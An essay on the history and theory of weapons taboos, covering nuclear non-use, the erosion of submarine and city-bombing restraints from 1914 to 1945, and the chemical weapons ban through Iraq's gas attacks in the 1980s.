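# How taboos on weapons technologies erode, and the signs that one is eroding

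## What a weapons taboo is

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a particular kind of weapon is wrong, held so strongly that people treat its use as shameful or unthinkable even where it would help them win. Political scientists apply the term mostly to nuclear and chemical weapons. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Several states have used poison gas since the First World War, though rarely, and often while denying it. Scholars have argued since the 1990s about how much of this restraint comes from moral belief and how much from fear and calculation. The question matters in practice because the two kinds of restraint would break down in different ways.

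Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had occupied Kuwait with what was then the world's fourth-largest army, and American experts worried about heavy losses in driving it out. Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo* and in a 2007 book of the same name, asks why the United States did not use a small nuclear weapon on Iraqi troops in the desert, where it would have had military value and killed few civilians. The US government barely considered it. President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not answer even an Iraqi chemical attack with nuclear or chemical weapons.

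An exchange from that autumn could reflect a taboo on nuclear weapons, doubts about their military usefulness, or both. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to explore nuclear strikes on Iraqi units. "We're not going to let that genie loose," Powell replied, according to Time's *My American Journey*, which draws on Powell's memoir. Cheney later recalled, in remarks quoted by the security news site The Cipher Brief, that he had to ask several times for planning on a nuclear response. Both accounts suggest a taboo. But Powell did produce an analysis, which showed that seriously damaging just one dispersed armoured division would take a considerable number of tactical nuclear weapons (small ones, meant for the battlefield). The result unnerved him and he had the paper destroyed. Cheney therefore met reluctance and also got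 a discouraging estimate of the weapons needed, and either might have been enough to rule out the strikes.

### Norms, taboos and prudent habits

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how actors of a certain kind ought to behave. One example is that armies should not deliberately kill civilians. In the encyclopedia entry *Norms*, Dal Mastio and Panizza (2026) distinguish norms from preferences and habits. They add that people conform to a norm when they expect others to conform too, and to approve. A norm can therefore weaken merely because people misjudge what others think.

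A *taboo* is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable or shameful, whatever the benefit. *Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald, 1996) retells an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A proposal in the 1970s would have generated electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. The plan threatened nobody and promised to be ecologically clean, but arms controllers and energy analysts rejected it almost universally. Schelling observed that they did so without argument, as if the objections were too obvious to state.

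*Non-use* means that nobody has used a weapon, whatever the reason. The standard example is the nuclear record since Nagasaki. Tannenwald counts only dropping or launching a weapon as use, and leaves out tests and threats, so even repeated threats of nuclear war would not break the record. She also insists that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself, and much confusion comes from treating the two as the same.

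A norm's *robustness* is how far actors both accept it in words and follow it in conduct. Dal Mastio and Panizza list four indicators that the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann proposed in 2019: acceptance in treaties and public statements, third parties' reactions to violations, compliance, and incorporation into institutions. Words and conduct can differ. No nuclear-armed state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, but as of 2022 none had signed the treaty that bans them, according to *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* (MacDonald 2022), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists.

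*Erosion* is a lasting decline in how far actors accept and obey a norm, so a single violation is not enough. The restraints on bombing cities eroded during the Second World War. Tannenwald recounts that by 1945, years of incendiary raids had weakened the older moral codes so much that Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, could later say that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other modern explosive.

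A taboo differs from a prudent habit in what would end it. A state with a prudent habit avoids a weapon because the disadvantages of using it outweigh the benefits. If that changed, a sensible leader would use it. Under a taboo, that comparison does not settle the matter, and quite often nobody makes it. In an ordinary year, an outside observer cannot tell the two apart.

### Why deterrence alone does not explain the record

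Deterrence means dissuading an adversary by threatening unacceptable harm, and the usual account of nuclear and chemical non-use is that each side feared retaliation in kind. Price and Tannenwald begin with cases where there was no such threat. The United States had a virtual nuclear monopoly for roughly the first ten years after 1945, but did not use nuclear weapons in the crises over Berlin, Korea and the islands off the Chinese coast. Britain did not use them against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union did not use them to escape defeat in Afghanistan. The cases they cite for gas include the Spanish Civil War, Korea and the French war in Indochina, among others. Their strongest case is the Pacific in the Second World War, where the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels, although it had no gas attack to fear in return and even the most cautious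 interpretation of American tests was that gas would work.

Even if fear of retaliation kept gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, it did not stop the same governments from carrying out incendiary raids and submarine attacks on merchant ships, though they had every reason to fear retaliation for those too. Price and Tannenwald argue that the fear worked for gas because people had already set it apart as a special kind of weapon, one that a government might decide not to use. They also argue that military unpreparedness, which historians often give as a reason for restraint, existed partly because law and disgust had kept gas from becoming standard equipment.

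They also reject the claim that states only give up useless weapons. Soldiers have rated both chemical and nuclear weapons highly at various times, and the United States originally built its nuclear arsenal as a cheaper substitute for conventional forces. The claim is also often circular, because people infer that a weapon was useless from the fact that nobody used it, then cite its uselessness to explain why nobody used it. Nor does a ban always form when it would benefit everyone. The armies of the First World War would have gained enormously from jointly giving up machine guns, but no taboo on machine guns ever formed. A ban on gas did form, but Price's history of it shows that it owed a good deal to luck.

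The two authors conclude that the taboos were a necessary condition for the pattern of non-use, but deny that they were its only cause. They also admit a gap in their design, since they did not study weapons that never acquired a taboo. Calling the taboos necessary assumes that gas would have become an ordinary munition without the stigma. That seems likely enough, given how many other horrific weapons did become ordinary, but no one can test it.

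### Cost, identity and the unconsidered option

A norm can restrain a government that does not believe in it. In 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to make tactical nuclear weapons as usable as any others. Price and Tannenwald find that when the two men discussed how to end the Korean War, public hostility to nuclear use worried them more than any material concern. They disagreed with the public but counted its disapproval as a disadvantage of using the weapons. A theorist who thinks only in terms of interests can easily accept that a norm works this way.

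A norm can also be part of a state's identity. John Sununu, Bush's chief of staff, reportedly dismissed using nuclear weapons in the Gulf by saying "we just don't do things like that", and the French president, François Mitterrand, spoke of "barbarian methods". Both remarks are about how the speaker's own kind of state behaves. But a rule for civilised states may not protect those considered uncivilised. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36 and argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation.

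A weapons taboo has its deepest effect on which options people consider at all. Tannenwald recounts how Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, tried to interest Washington in nuclear weapons for Vietnam. In 1965 he described to State Department planners a hypothetical device in which a nuclear explosion would drive conventional projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional effects. They unanimously opposed it, and also opposed a version in which the nuclear explosion would happen inside the United States. Cohen concluded that the taboo was against detonating a nuclear explosive in anger, regardless of its effects or location.

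By focusing attention on one kind of weapon, a taboo can also let others escape scrutiny, which Tannenwald calls a permissive effect. In the Gulf War, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, whose blast military officials compared to that of a small nuclear weapon, and drew far less criticism than it would have for using a nuclear weapon.

Restraint that rests on public disapproval will weaken if the public changes its mind, or if a leader thinks the act can stay secret. Restraint that rests on officials not considering a weapon an option at all is harder to weaken, but by the time they commission studies of its use, much of that restraint is already gone.

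### The case for prudence

A sceptic can explain the same record without appealing to shame or identity. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon through a group called JASON studied what battlefield nuclear weapons would achieve in Vietnam. They tried to keep moral and political judgments out of their report, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967), and still advised against using the weapons. The enemy moved in small groups under forest cover and offered few targets. Nuclear blasts could block jungle trails by felling trees, but a determined effort would reopen most of them in about a month, and "a tree can only be blown down once". Replacing the existing bombing campaign against North Vietnam's supply lines would have taken about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year.

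Using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would also have exposed American forces to retaliation. They were in 14 vulnerable bases, and Dyson and colleagues estimated that a coordinated strike with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, delivered from the perimeters, would essentially annihilate their ability to fight. They also expected nuclear use in Vietnam to greatly raise the long-term risk of nuclear guerrilla warfare elsewhere. On this analysis, low usefulness, retaliation and a bad precedent were each a reason to abstain. The Joint Chiefs had reasoned in a similar way about Korea in 1950. The stockpile was small, they saw few good targets, and they thought the Soviet Union would fear nuclear weapons less if a bomb failed to decide the battle.

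This weakens the list of cases with which Price and Tannenwald begin. An enemy without nuclear weapons may have a patron that owns some. Even without such a patron, Goddard and Larkin (2025) observe in their review of the debate in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a state may hold back for fear of making nuclear use more likely in later crises. Strategists call this self-deterrence. In *Taboo or tradition*, T. V. Paul (2010) takes a middle position. He argues that a real taboo forbids people even to discuss breaking it, whereas nuclear states write strategies for nuclear use and have considered it in many crises. He prefers to speak of a *tradition* of non-use, which rests on the damage that a user's reputation would suffer and which governments can abandon under enough pressure.

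Tannenwald distinguishes a taboo from concern about material costs by looking at what officials said in private. If only material costs mattered, the archives should contain talk of escalation, targets and stockpiles. If a taboo mattered, they should also contain remarks that using nuclear weapons is simply wrong, or is not done. She finds plenty of both. Her best evidence comes from people like Cohen, who wanted the weapon, resented the norm and had no reason to invent it. Even the JASON study gives her slight support, since Dyson and colleagues remark that the wide agreement against nuclear use in Vietnam usually rested on intuition rather than detailed analysis.

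Concern for reputation and public opinion is hard to classify, because both sides can cite it as evidence. A president who fears an outcry is calculating the consequences, but there would be no outcry if other people did not hold the norm. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that moral belief contributed to American nuclear restraint, but not to say how much, and it comes overwhelmingly from one country's files.

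New weapons may show whether states hold back because they dread mass slaughter or because nuclear explosions are taboo as such. Goddard and Larkin compare the 300-kiloton warhead of an American Minuteman missile with the newer B61-12 bomb, which can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons. They cite an estimate that a strike on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precision weapons. Weapons like these remove much of the first reason for restraint but should not affect the second.

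### Why erosion is hard to see

A taboo can weaken for years while nobody uses the weapon. By 2010, Paul noted, the United States, Russia, Britain and France had widened the conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons to include, for example, pre-emption against rogue states and terrorist groups. MacDonald makes the same point about tactical weapons and about Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats over Ukraine, which do not violate the taboo but still weaken the sense that nuclear use is unthinkable (though she takes some comfort from the United States' restraint in reply). Sometimes the weakness is visible only in archives. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, explains this as a conflict between norms, which can weaken a taboo's influence on the decision-maker. The United States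 never used gas against Japan, so the record of non-use does not show that one of its most senior soldiers was ready to use it.

A violation can also strengthen a taboo. In August 2013 a large chemical attack in Syria broke the norm against chemical weapons as flagrantly as anything in twenty-five years. Price argued in *Taboo or not taboo* (2013) that the attack was strengthening the taboo, because both sides denied responsibility and governments and publics in many countries reacted with outrage. He was writing about two months after the attack, too early to know whether the effect would last. The effect also depended on how others responded. A writer for the American Legion (2013), the US veterans' organisation, contrasted President Obama's response with that of the Reagan administration, which had played down Iraq's use of gas in the 1980s, and concluded that somebody has to uphold a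 norm when others violate it.

Open argument about a norm is also hard to interpret. Goddard and Larkin stress that people constantly dispute what norms mean and which one applies, and that such disputes are not necessarily a sign of decay. If we measure erosion by counting explosions or disputes, we will therefore miss a good deal of it and see some where there is none.

Uses of weapons that rely on artificial intelligence are hard even to count. A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Engineers can build this autonomy into many weapons, from drones to the guns that protect ships against missiles, and an observer who sees a drone strike usually cannot tell whether a person chose the target. It is also unclear whether a prohibition existed before such weapons came into use. Dal Mastio and Panizza cite work by Ingvild Bode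 and Hendrik Huelss, who argue that norms for these weapons can grow out of developing, testing and deploying them, without public debate or a treaty. On that view, military practice may settle what counts as acceptable before a taboo forms.

AI-enabled mass surveillance is the automated identification, tracking or profiling of whole populations without individual suspicion. It is not a weapon, and no single event like a detonation marks its use. Governments can use it on their own residents in peacetime, often with tools they also use for ordinary police work, and there is no long record of non-use for a taboo to explain. Any claim that a taboo on it is eroding therefore first needs evidence that the taboo exists.

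## Submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of cities, 1914 to 1945

The rules for attacking merchant ships were clearly older than the submarine. Under the customary law of naval war, a warship that met a merchant ship had to stop it and check its papers and cargo, a procedure called visit and search. Before sinking the ship, the warship's captain had to put everyone aboard in a safe place. Cruisers could usually do this, but submarines had small crews and no room for prisoners. Their hulls were also thin, so surfacing to give a warning exposed them to any merchant ship with a gun.

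### The first campaigns and the treaties that followed

On 4 February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. Its submarines would sink enemy merchant ships there without warning, and neutral ships entered at their own risk. The German government called this a reprisal for the British blockade, which cut off food as well as arms. In May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing nearly 1,200 people, more than 120 of them American. American protests led Germany to restrict the campaign in 1915 and again in 1916. On 1 February 1917 it lifted the restrictions, gambling that it could starve Britain into peace before American troops could make a difference. The United States declared war that April.

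*The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, by the legal scholars Mallison and Mallison, presents the German case sympathetically. The German case was that merchant ships that sailed in convoy or had orders to attack submarines were doing the work of warships, that the declared zones warned neutrals, and that gunfire from a blockading cruiser was no more humane than a torpedo. Britain and the United States rejected this reasoning, and after the war they tried to write their view into law.

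At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Britain proposed abolishing submarines. Its delegate Lord Lee called the submarine "a weapon of murder and piracy". The other naval powers deplored what Germany had done but wanted to keep their own submarines. An American advisory committee assured the conference that the United States would never want unlimited submarine warfare, and that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried it. When the Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, the American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law was better understood and that a definition would only weaken it. The draft treaty would have punished violators as if for piracy, even if they were following orders. France refused to ratify it, and it never took effect.

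Governments agreed on a milder text in Article 22 of the London Naval Treaty of 1930. Submarines had to follow the same rules as surface ships. No warship could sink a merchant ship before getting its passengers, crew and papers to safety, unless the merchant ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats did not count as safe unless the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but that November its parties carried this article over into the London Protocol, with no time limit. By July 1938 the Protocol had 11 signatories and 37 further parties, according to Hansard (1938), the record of British parliamentary debates. Germany had joined, and Japan and the United States had signed.

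In a report of 3 April 1930, the lawyers who drafted the 1930 text recorded that a merchant vessel lost its protection while taking part in hostilities, but they left open what counted as taking part.

### How the submarine rule gave way

Germany copied the Protocol into the prize code issued to its submarine commanders. But on 3 September 1939, the first day of war with Britain, the submarine U-30 torpedoed the liner Athenia without warning, killing more than a hundred people. The captain had apparently mistaken it for an armed cruiser. The German government denied responsibility, its newspapers blamed Winston Churchill, and the navy had the submarine's log altered. German leaders evidently thought the rule was still strong enough that they should hide the violation.

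The navy then loosened its orders by stages:

- In late September 1939 it let commanders attack merchant ships that used their radios when ordered to stop.
- In early October it let them attack armed merchant ships without warning.
- By 17 October, according to the defence counsel whom Mallison and Mallison cite, it had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships.
- In January 1940 it allowed sinkings without warning near enemy coasts wherever Germany could pretend that a mine was responsible.
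- On 17 August 1940 Germany publicly proclaimed a total blockade of Britain, in which its forces would also sink neutral ships.

In less than a year Germany had moved from denying one sinking to announcing a policy of sinking on sight. It could cite a British action as grounds for most of these steps. The Admiralty's 1938 handbook for merchant captains allowed them to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning, and later instructions told them that it had. From the summer of 1940 Britain also denied port facilities throughout the Commonwealth to any ship without a British warrant, which pushed neutral ships into Allied service. Mallison and Mallison go so far as to say that no neutral merchant ship in the Atlantic zones was still entitled to immunity.

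The United States adopted unrestricted warfare in a single step. At 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941, the day of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered his forces to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, a review of a book by the submarine officer Joel Holwitt, says this reversed a principle that American governments had defended since the country's founding, that civilian ships could cross the oceans freely. The order was secret, so neutral states got no notice of it. This did little harm because the only significant neutral traffic in the Pacific was Soviet.

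Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet for most of the war, later justified the order as a response to Japan's attacks that day. But StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits Holwitt with refuting the view that the navy turned to unrestricted warfare only because of Pearl Harbor. If officers had already been preparing the policy, reprisal was at most part of the reason. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage Japan lost, and the public outrage that the advisory committee had predicted never came.

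### The judgment on Dönitz

Admiral Karl Dönitz had commanded Germany's submarines and then its whole navy. At Nuremberg the Allies charged him, among other things, with waging unrestricted submarine warfare contrary to the 1936 Protocol. The tribunal declined to convict him for attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had broken the Protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships on sight inside the declared zones. The judges reasoned that the governments that wrote the Protocol had known about such zones from the previous war and had made no exception for them.

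The guilty finding meant that the submarine rules survived in law, but the judges did not count his breaches of them when setting his ten-year sentence. They cited the American campaign in the Pacific and a British order of May 1940 to sink all ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway.

Mallison and Mallison think that even the finding of guilt was wrong. Neutral ships sailed in the same convoys as British ones, and they see no sense in a zone that was lawful against British ships but unlawful against neutral ones. In their view, the Protocol never protected ships that served a war effort, and both sides in the war interpreted it that way. This is a dispute over application, that is, over whether an accepted rule covers a given case. The drafters' report of 1930 lends support to their reading. But in a war that drew in whole economies, that reading leaves very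 few ships protected, and whether a ship counts as "merchant" comes to depend on facts that a submarine commander could seldom check through a periscope. The naval scholar Robert Tucker, whom they criticise for taking the text too literally, judged that conduct in the Second World War had fallen far below the standard of the First.

According to the trial records at Harvard Law School, Germany's defence lawyers argued that the naval powers had deliberately left criminal penalties out of the 1930 treaty. Some people on the winning side sympathised with them. The Navy Department Library's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* condenses a report by three American naval officers who attended the trial and called the prosecution of military men an anomaly.

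Courts were less lenient about the killing of survivors. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship Laconia, found Italian prisoners among the people in the water, and called openly for help in rescuing them. An American bomber attacked the submarine while it was towing lifeboats. In response, Dönitz forbade his crews to rescue anyone except people with useful information. The tribunal censured that order but did not convict him of ordering murder. British military courts did convict a flotilla commander who had told his captains that killing survivors was acceptable. They also convicted Heinz Eck, whose crew had fired for about five hours on the wreckage and survivors of the Greek steamer Peleus in 1944, and sentenced him and two of his officers to death.

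Allied forces had done the same. After the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in March 1943, American aircraft and torpedo boats killed Japanese soldiers in lifeboats and on rafts, and nobody investigated. The US Navy's official historian, Samuel Eliot Morison, called it "a grisly task, but a military necessity", on the grounds that the men might otherwise have swum ashore and rejoined the fight.

### Promises about bombing

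The law on bombing cities was much weaker than the law on attacking merchant ships. The Hague Regulations of 1907 prohibited bombarding undefended towns by any means, but few large towns in an industrial war were plainly undefended. German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War.

A commission of jurists drafted rules of air warfare at The Hague in 1923. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorise civilians (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War*, 1923). Article 24 allowed attacks only on military objectives, but these included important arms factories and transport lines used for military purposes. If a crew could not hit such a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they were not to attack it. The rule was looser near the fighting on land, where a large enough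 concentration of troops could justify bombing a town.

No government ratified the rules. The major powers thought them unrealistic, according to the Peace Palace Library's *Air Warfare and International Law*. A 1934 U.S. Naval Institute article still called them the best thinking available on the subject. Some strategists of the period disputed the principle itself, arguing that the threat of devastated cities would deter wars or end them quickly.

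By 1938 Japanese aircraft were bombing Chinese cities, and German and Italian aircraft had bombed Spanish ones. The Assembly of the League of Nations, with 49 states represented, adopted three principles proposed by Britain (Hansard, 1939): intentional bombing of civilians was illegal, targets had to be identifiable military objectives, and crews had to take care not to bomb nearby civilians through negligence. China's delegate, Wellington Koo, went further and asked states to stop supplying offenders with the means of military aviation. Poland's delegate said he could accept general rules but not even indirect condemnation of any particular situation, according to a New Zealand delegate's report at the National Library of New Zealand. The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* (1938) said the British proposals had little more than "a melancholy academic interest", since an agreement would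 be worth something only if people trusted others to observe it. In March 1939 a member of parliament asked when the resolution would come into operation, and the minister replied that the question was under consideration.

On 1 September 1939, as Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt (1939) asked each government to pledge publicly not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities, provided that its opponents also held back. France agreed the same day, in a reply forwarded by the American ambassador, Bullitt (1939), but reserved the right to act as it saw fit if the enemy did not hold back. Hitler endorsed the appeal "unconditionally", but added that the opposing air forces would have to follow the same rule. Hansard's *War and Civilians* (1939) prints his reply next to a German promise not to use poison gas, which carried much the same condition. Germany did not use gas on the battlefield, so the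 condition alone cannot explain why the promise about bombing failed.

### From Warsaw to Tokyo

German aircraft bombed Polish towns from the first days of the war. Later in September 1939, the American chargé in Berlin, Kirk (1939), sent Washington a German communiqué that blamed the Polish authorities. It claimed that they had turned the towns into war zones by calling on civilians to resist there, and that they alone were responsible for the consequences. The American envoy in Poland reported to the U.S. State Department (1939) that in many cases he found it hard to see anything but a deliberate intention to terrorise. In his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians*, Roosevelt again appealed to the belligerents to renew their orders against bombing civilians.

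Between Britain and Germany the restraint held for about eight months. British bombers attacked warships and dropped leaflets. It then gave way through a series of raids that each government could present as a mistake or as an answer to the other side:

- On 10 May 1940 German aircraft bombed the German city of Freiburg by mistake and killed 57 people. The German government blamed the Allies.
- On 14 May they destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, which Dutch troops were defending, while talks about its surrender were under way. The next day the British cabinet approved raids on oil and railway targets in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region.
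- On 24 August German crews dropped bombs on central London, apparently because they were lost. British bombers attacked Berlin the following night, aiming at industrial targets.
- On 4 September Hitler promised revenge, and on 7 September his air force began the mass raids on London known as the Blitz.
- On 16 December, a month after a devastating raid on Coventry, the British attacked Mannheim. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed by Laurence Rees in *Morality of British area bombing*, identifies this as the first British raid with a city itself as the target.

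Reprisal does not explain why Britain went on to target cities. In August 1941 an official study of photographs found that, of the British crews who believed they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. The Air Ministry could have improved navigation or reduced the campaign, but it chose bigger targets. In a directive of February 1942 it ordered Bomber Command to concentrate on "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially industrial workers. The commentary in *Area bombing*, a film on Rees's history site, notes that before the war the British government would have considered such an order unlawful. It attributes the change to a practical problem, that average crews could reliably find only large cities at night. Sir Arthur Harris, the commander most associated with the policy, took over Bomber Command just after the directive was issued.

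Harris wanted to show, with few losses, what area bombing could do. According to the Canadian official history, he chose Lübeck because the port was fairly easy to find, had weak defences and would burn well, with its narrow streets and old timbered houses. The directive listed it as an alternative industrial target. On the night of 28–29 March 1942, 234 aircraft attacked it. Officials wrote of "de-housing" workers, and ministers kept assuring Parliament that the targets were military. Biddle thinks some of those involved could not quite face what the words meant. British bombers were soon routinely aiming at city centres, and their raids killed tens of thousands of people in Hamburg in 1943 and about 25,000 in Dresden in 1945.

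American airmen had entered the war committed to precise attacks in daylight. In Europe their commanders denied having any policy of bombing whole cities and blamed inaccuracy for the area damage they caused. Over Japan, cloud and violent high-altitude winds ruined the attacks on aircraft factories, so General Curtis LeMay changed the method. On the night of 9–10 March 1945 he sent more than 300 heavy bombers in low over Tokyo to drop incendiaries on one of the most crowded districts in the world. They burned about 16 square miles and killed perhaps 100,000 people. American officers justified the raid by citing the small workshops scattered among the houses, which did supply larger arms factories. By August American bombers had burned more than 60 other Japanese cities.

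### Why gas was different

In the Second World War, belligerents broke the submarine rule within weeks and, in the west, the bombing rule within months, while the ban on gas largely held. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, used this contrast to test what makes a norm effective. If effectiveness depended on the quality of the rule, governments should have kept best to rules that were clear, had survived earlier challenges and had wide formal acceptance. The submarine rule was clear and detailed, even covering lifeboats, and nearly fifty states had accepted it. The bombing rule was vague and had no treaty behind it, yet in the west it lasted longer than the submarine rule.

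Legro's explanation is organisational culture, meaning each armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. These beliefs shape what a service trains for, buys and plans, and so which options its leaders can offer a government in a crisis. They also affect how its officers interpret an enemy's ambiguous act, such as stray bombs on a city. The German navy's submariners saw attacks on trade as their main purpose and pressed for looser orders from the beginning. The British navy thought in terms of battle fleets and paid little attention to using submarines against merchant ships. The Royal Air Force had built its identity on strategic bombing, whereas the German air force had trained mostly to support the army. No major service had built its way of fighting around gas.

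A simpler explanation would be that states broke the rules when keeping them meant giving up a large military advantage. Britain and Japan were islands that depended on shipping, so submarines offered a way to defeat them. Bombers that could not find targets smaller than a city were useless unless they bombed cities. On this view, gas offered less of an advantage, so states had less reason to use it.

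Some of the evidence fits that view poorly. In September 1939 Germany had only 57 submarines, fewer than half of them suited to the Atlantic, and unrestricted submarine warfare had already helped bring the United States into a war against it. The navy pushed ahead even though the immediate gain was small and the risk large. British submarines mostly kept to the rules until April 1940, although ships carrying iron ore to Germany down the Norwegian coast were an obvious target. Britain also had a selfish reason to uphold the rules, which protected its own imports. In March 1942, when area bombing was just getting going, Churchill considered it "better than doing nothing" but not decisive, according to the Government of Canada.

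The American cases suggest that usefulness mattered more than culture. The US Navy had trained its submarines to work with the battle fleet against warships, but it ordered them to attack merchant shipping within hours of the war's beginning. The army's airmen were deeply committed to precision bombing, but they gave it up over Japan when it failed. Culture seems to explain fairly well who broke a rule first, but rather less well how all sides were fighting after several years of a desperate war. It is also easier to describe a service's culture once we know how the service behaved, and Legro's evidence comes from a few countries in one war. His negative finding is better supported, because a precise and widely accepted treaty did not preserve the submarine rule.

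### What governments rebuilt after 1945

No Allied tribunal convicted anyone for bombing cities, which both sides had done. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 gave civilians more protection, chiefly those in enemy hands, but did little about bombing. Detailed rules came in 1977 with Additional Protocol I to the Conventions. Its rules on protecting civilians extend to air attacks on targets on land, as an ICRC casebook explains. The treaty also addresses the main excuses given for bombing cities between 1940 and 1945. It forbids attacking civilians in reprisal and treating separate military targets scattered through a city as one large target, and it requires commanders to take precautions against error. The United States signed the treaty but has never ratified it, and Britain reserved a limited right of reprisal when it ratified in 1998.

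The submarine rules of 1936 remain in force. The Swedish legal database lagen.nu lists 53 parties in *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936), though lawyers still disagree about which ships the rules protect. In 1949 governments strengthened the duty to survivors through the Second Geneva Convention, which requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect the shipwrecked without delay. *Submarines Cannot Escape the Reach of International Law* (Klein, Purcell and McNally, 2026) cites the sinking of the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena by the American submarine USS Charlotte in March 2026 as showing why the rules on targeting and rescue still matter. The 1936 rules did not require the submarine to warn the frigate, because it was a warship, but the duty to survivors also covers warships' crews.

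## Chemical weapons, from the Geneva Protocol to tear gas in Ukraine

The 1922 submarine treaty, which never took effect, also contained an article against poison gas. Governments adopted the gas article again at Geneva in 1925, and nearly every state has since joined the broader treaty that grew out of it. States have broken this ban in several wars, so it provides more evidence than the nuclear record about how violations affect a taboo.

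### How the ban formed

In *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1995), Richard Price asks why gas kept its stigma when so many other new weapons did not. Part of the background is a much older contempt for poison. During the Crimean War, the British rejected a plan to send choking smoke at the enemy from ships because they thought no honourable combatant could use it. When governments met at The Hague in 1899 to write down the laws of land war, they banned poison with little discussion and no controversy.

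Gas shells did not yet exist when a subcommission on explosives discussed them at the 1899 Hague conference. The delegates agreed on a declaration that barred its parties, in wars among themselves, from using projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The American naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, opposed it. He saw no logic in sparing soldiers from gas while navies remained free to blow open a warship at midnight and drown its crew. The United States rejected the ban at both Hague conferences, though one American remarked that other delegates tended "to attach odium" to this position. The other governments gave up very little by renouncing a weapon that nobody possessed, which is one of the accidents that helped the taboo to form.

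The 1899 Hague declaration against gas projectiles did not prevent gas warfare in the First World War. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. German officials argued that the declaration did not cover cylinders because they were not projectiles. The Allies denounced the attack and used gas themselves within months. By 1918 all the main armies on the Western Front routinely fired gas shells, and gas had killed perhaps 90,000 soldiers. Price notes that people who called gas cruel rarely compared it with high explosives, though opponents of a ban did.

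Gas could easily have become an ordinary munition after that. But the Treaty of Versailles, in forbidding Germany to make or import gas, described its use as already prohibited. The drafters at Washington in 1922 and Geneva in 1925 borrowed this wording, so a rule that every major army had just broken appeared in each new text as settled law. The Geneva conference had met to regulate the arms trade. The United States proposed a ban on exporting gas, countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them at the mercy of countries that had one, and the delegates settled on a ban on use. Fear also helped, because many people expected bombers to drop gas on cities. Price wrote in 2013 that propagandists had exaggerated this danger in ways that backfired on them.

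The Geneva Protocol did not ban states from owning gas. Most of its members also reserved the right to use gas against a state that used it first, so in practice they had promised only not to start gas warfare.

### Restraint in Europe, tolerance elsewhere

Both sides entered the Second World War expecting gas to be used. Germany had secretly developed tabun, a nerve agent that kills by making the muscles seize up until breathing stops. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe, although Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with it on an enormous scale. Fear of retaliation, a lack of preparation and the military cultures that Legro describes all contributed to the restraint on the battlefield. Price partly credits luck, since the circumstances most likely to have ended that restraint never arose. They came closer to arising in the Pacific. By 1945 President Roosevelt, who had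 firmly opposed using gas, was dead, and racist propaganda had made gassing the Japanese more acceptable to much of the American public.

The abstention began partly out of fear and luck, but people later treated it as evidence of a moral rule and used it to argue for the ban. At a 1990 US Senate hearing on Iraq's use of gas, someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them, though nobody present knew why he had not.

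The ban protected people outside Europe less well. Japan used gas against Chinese forces from 1937, and Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. According to Price, governments had long protested less about gas when its victims lived outside the industrialised world.

Iraq's war with Iran followed this pattern. Iraqi forces used mustard gas on Iranian troops from 1983, and later tabun. United Nations experts confirmed chemical attacks in 1984, but the Security Council did not condemn Iraq by name until 1986 and never imposed sanctions for the attacks. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing as many as 5,000 people. That July the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, publicly acknowledged that Iraq had used chemical weapons and said Iran had used them first. After several years of weak reactions, the Iraqi government evidently felt able to defend what it had earlier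 denied.

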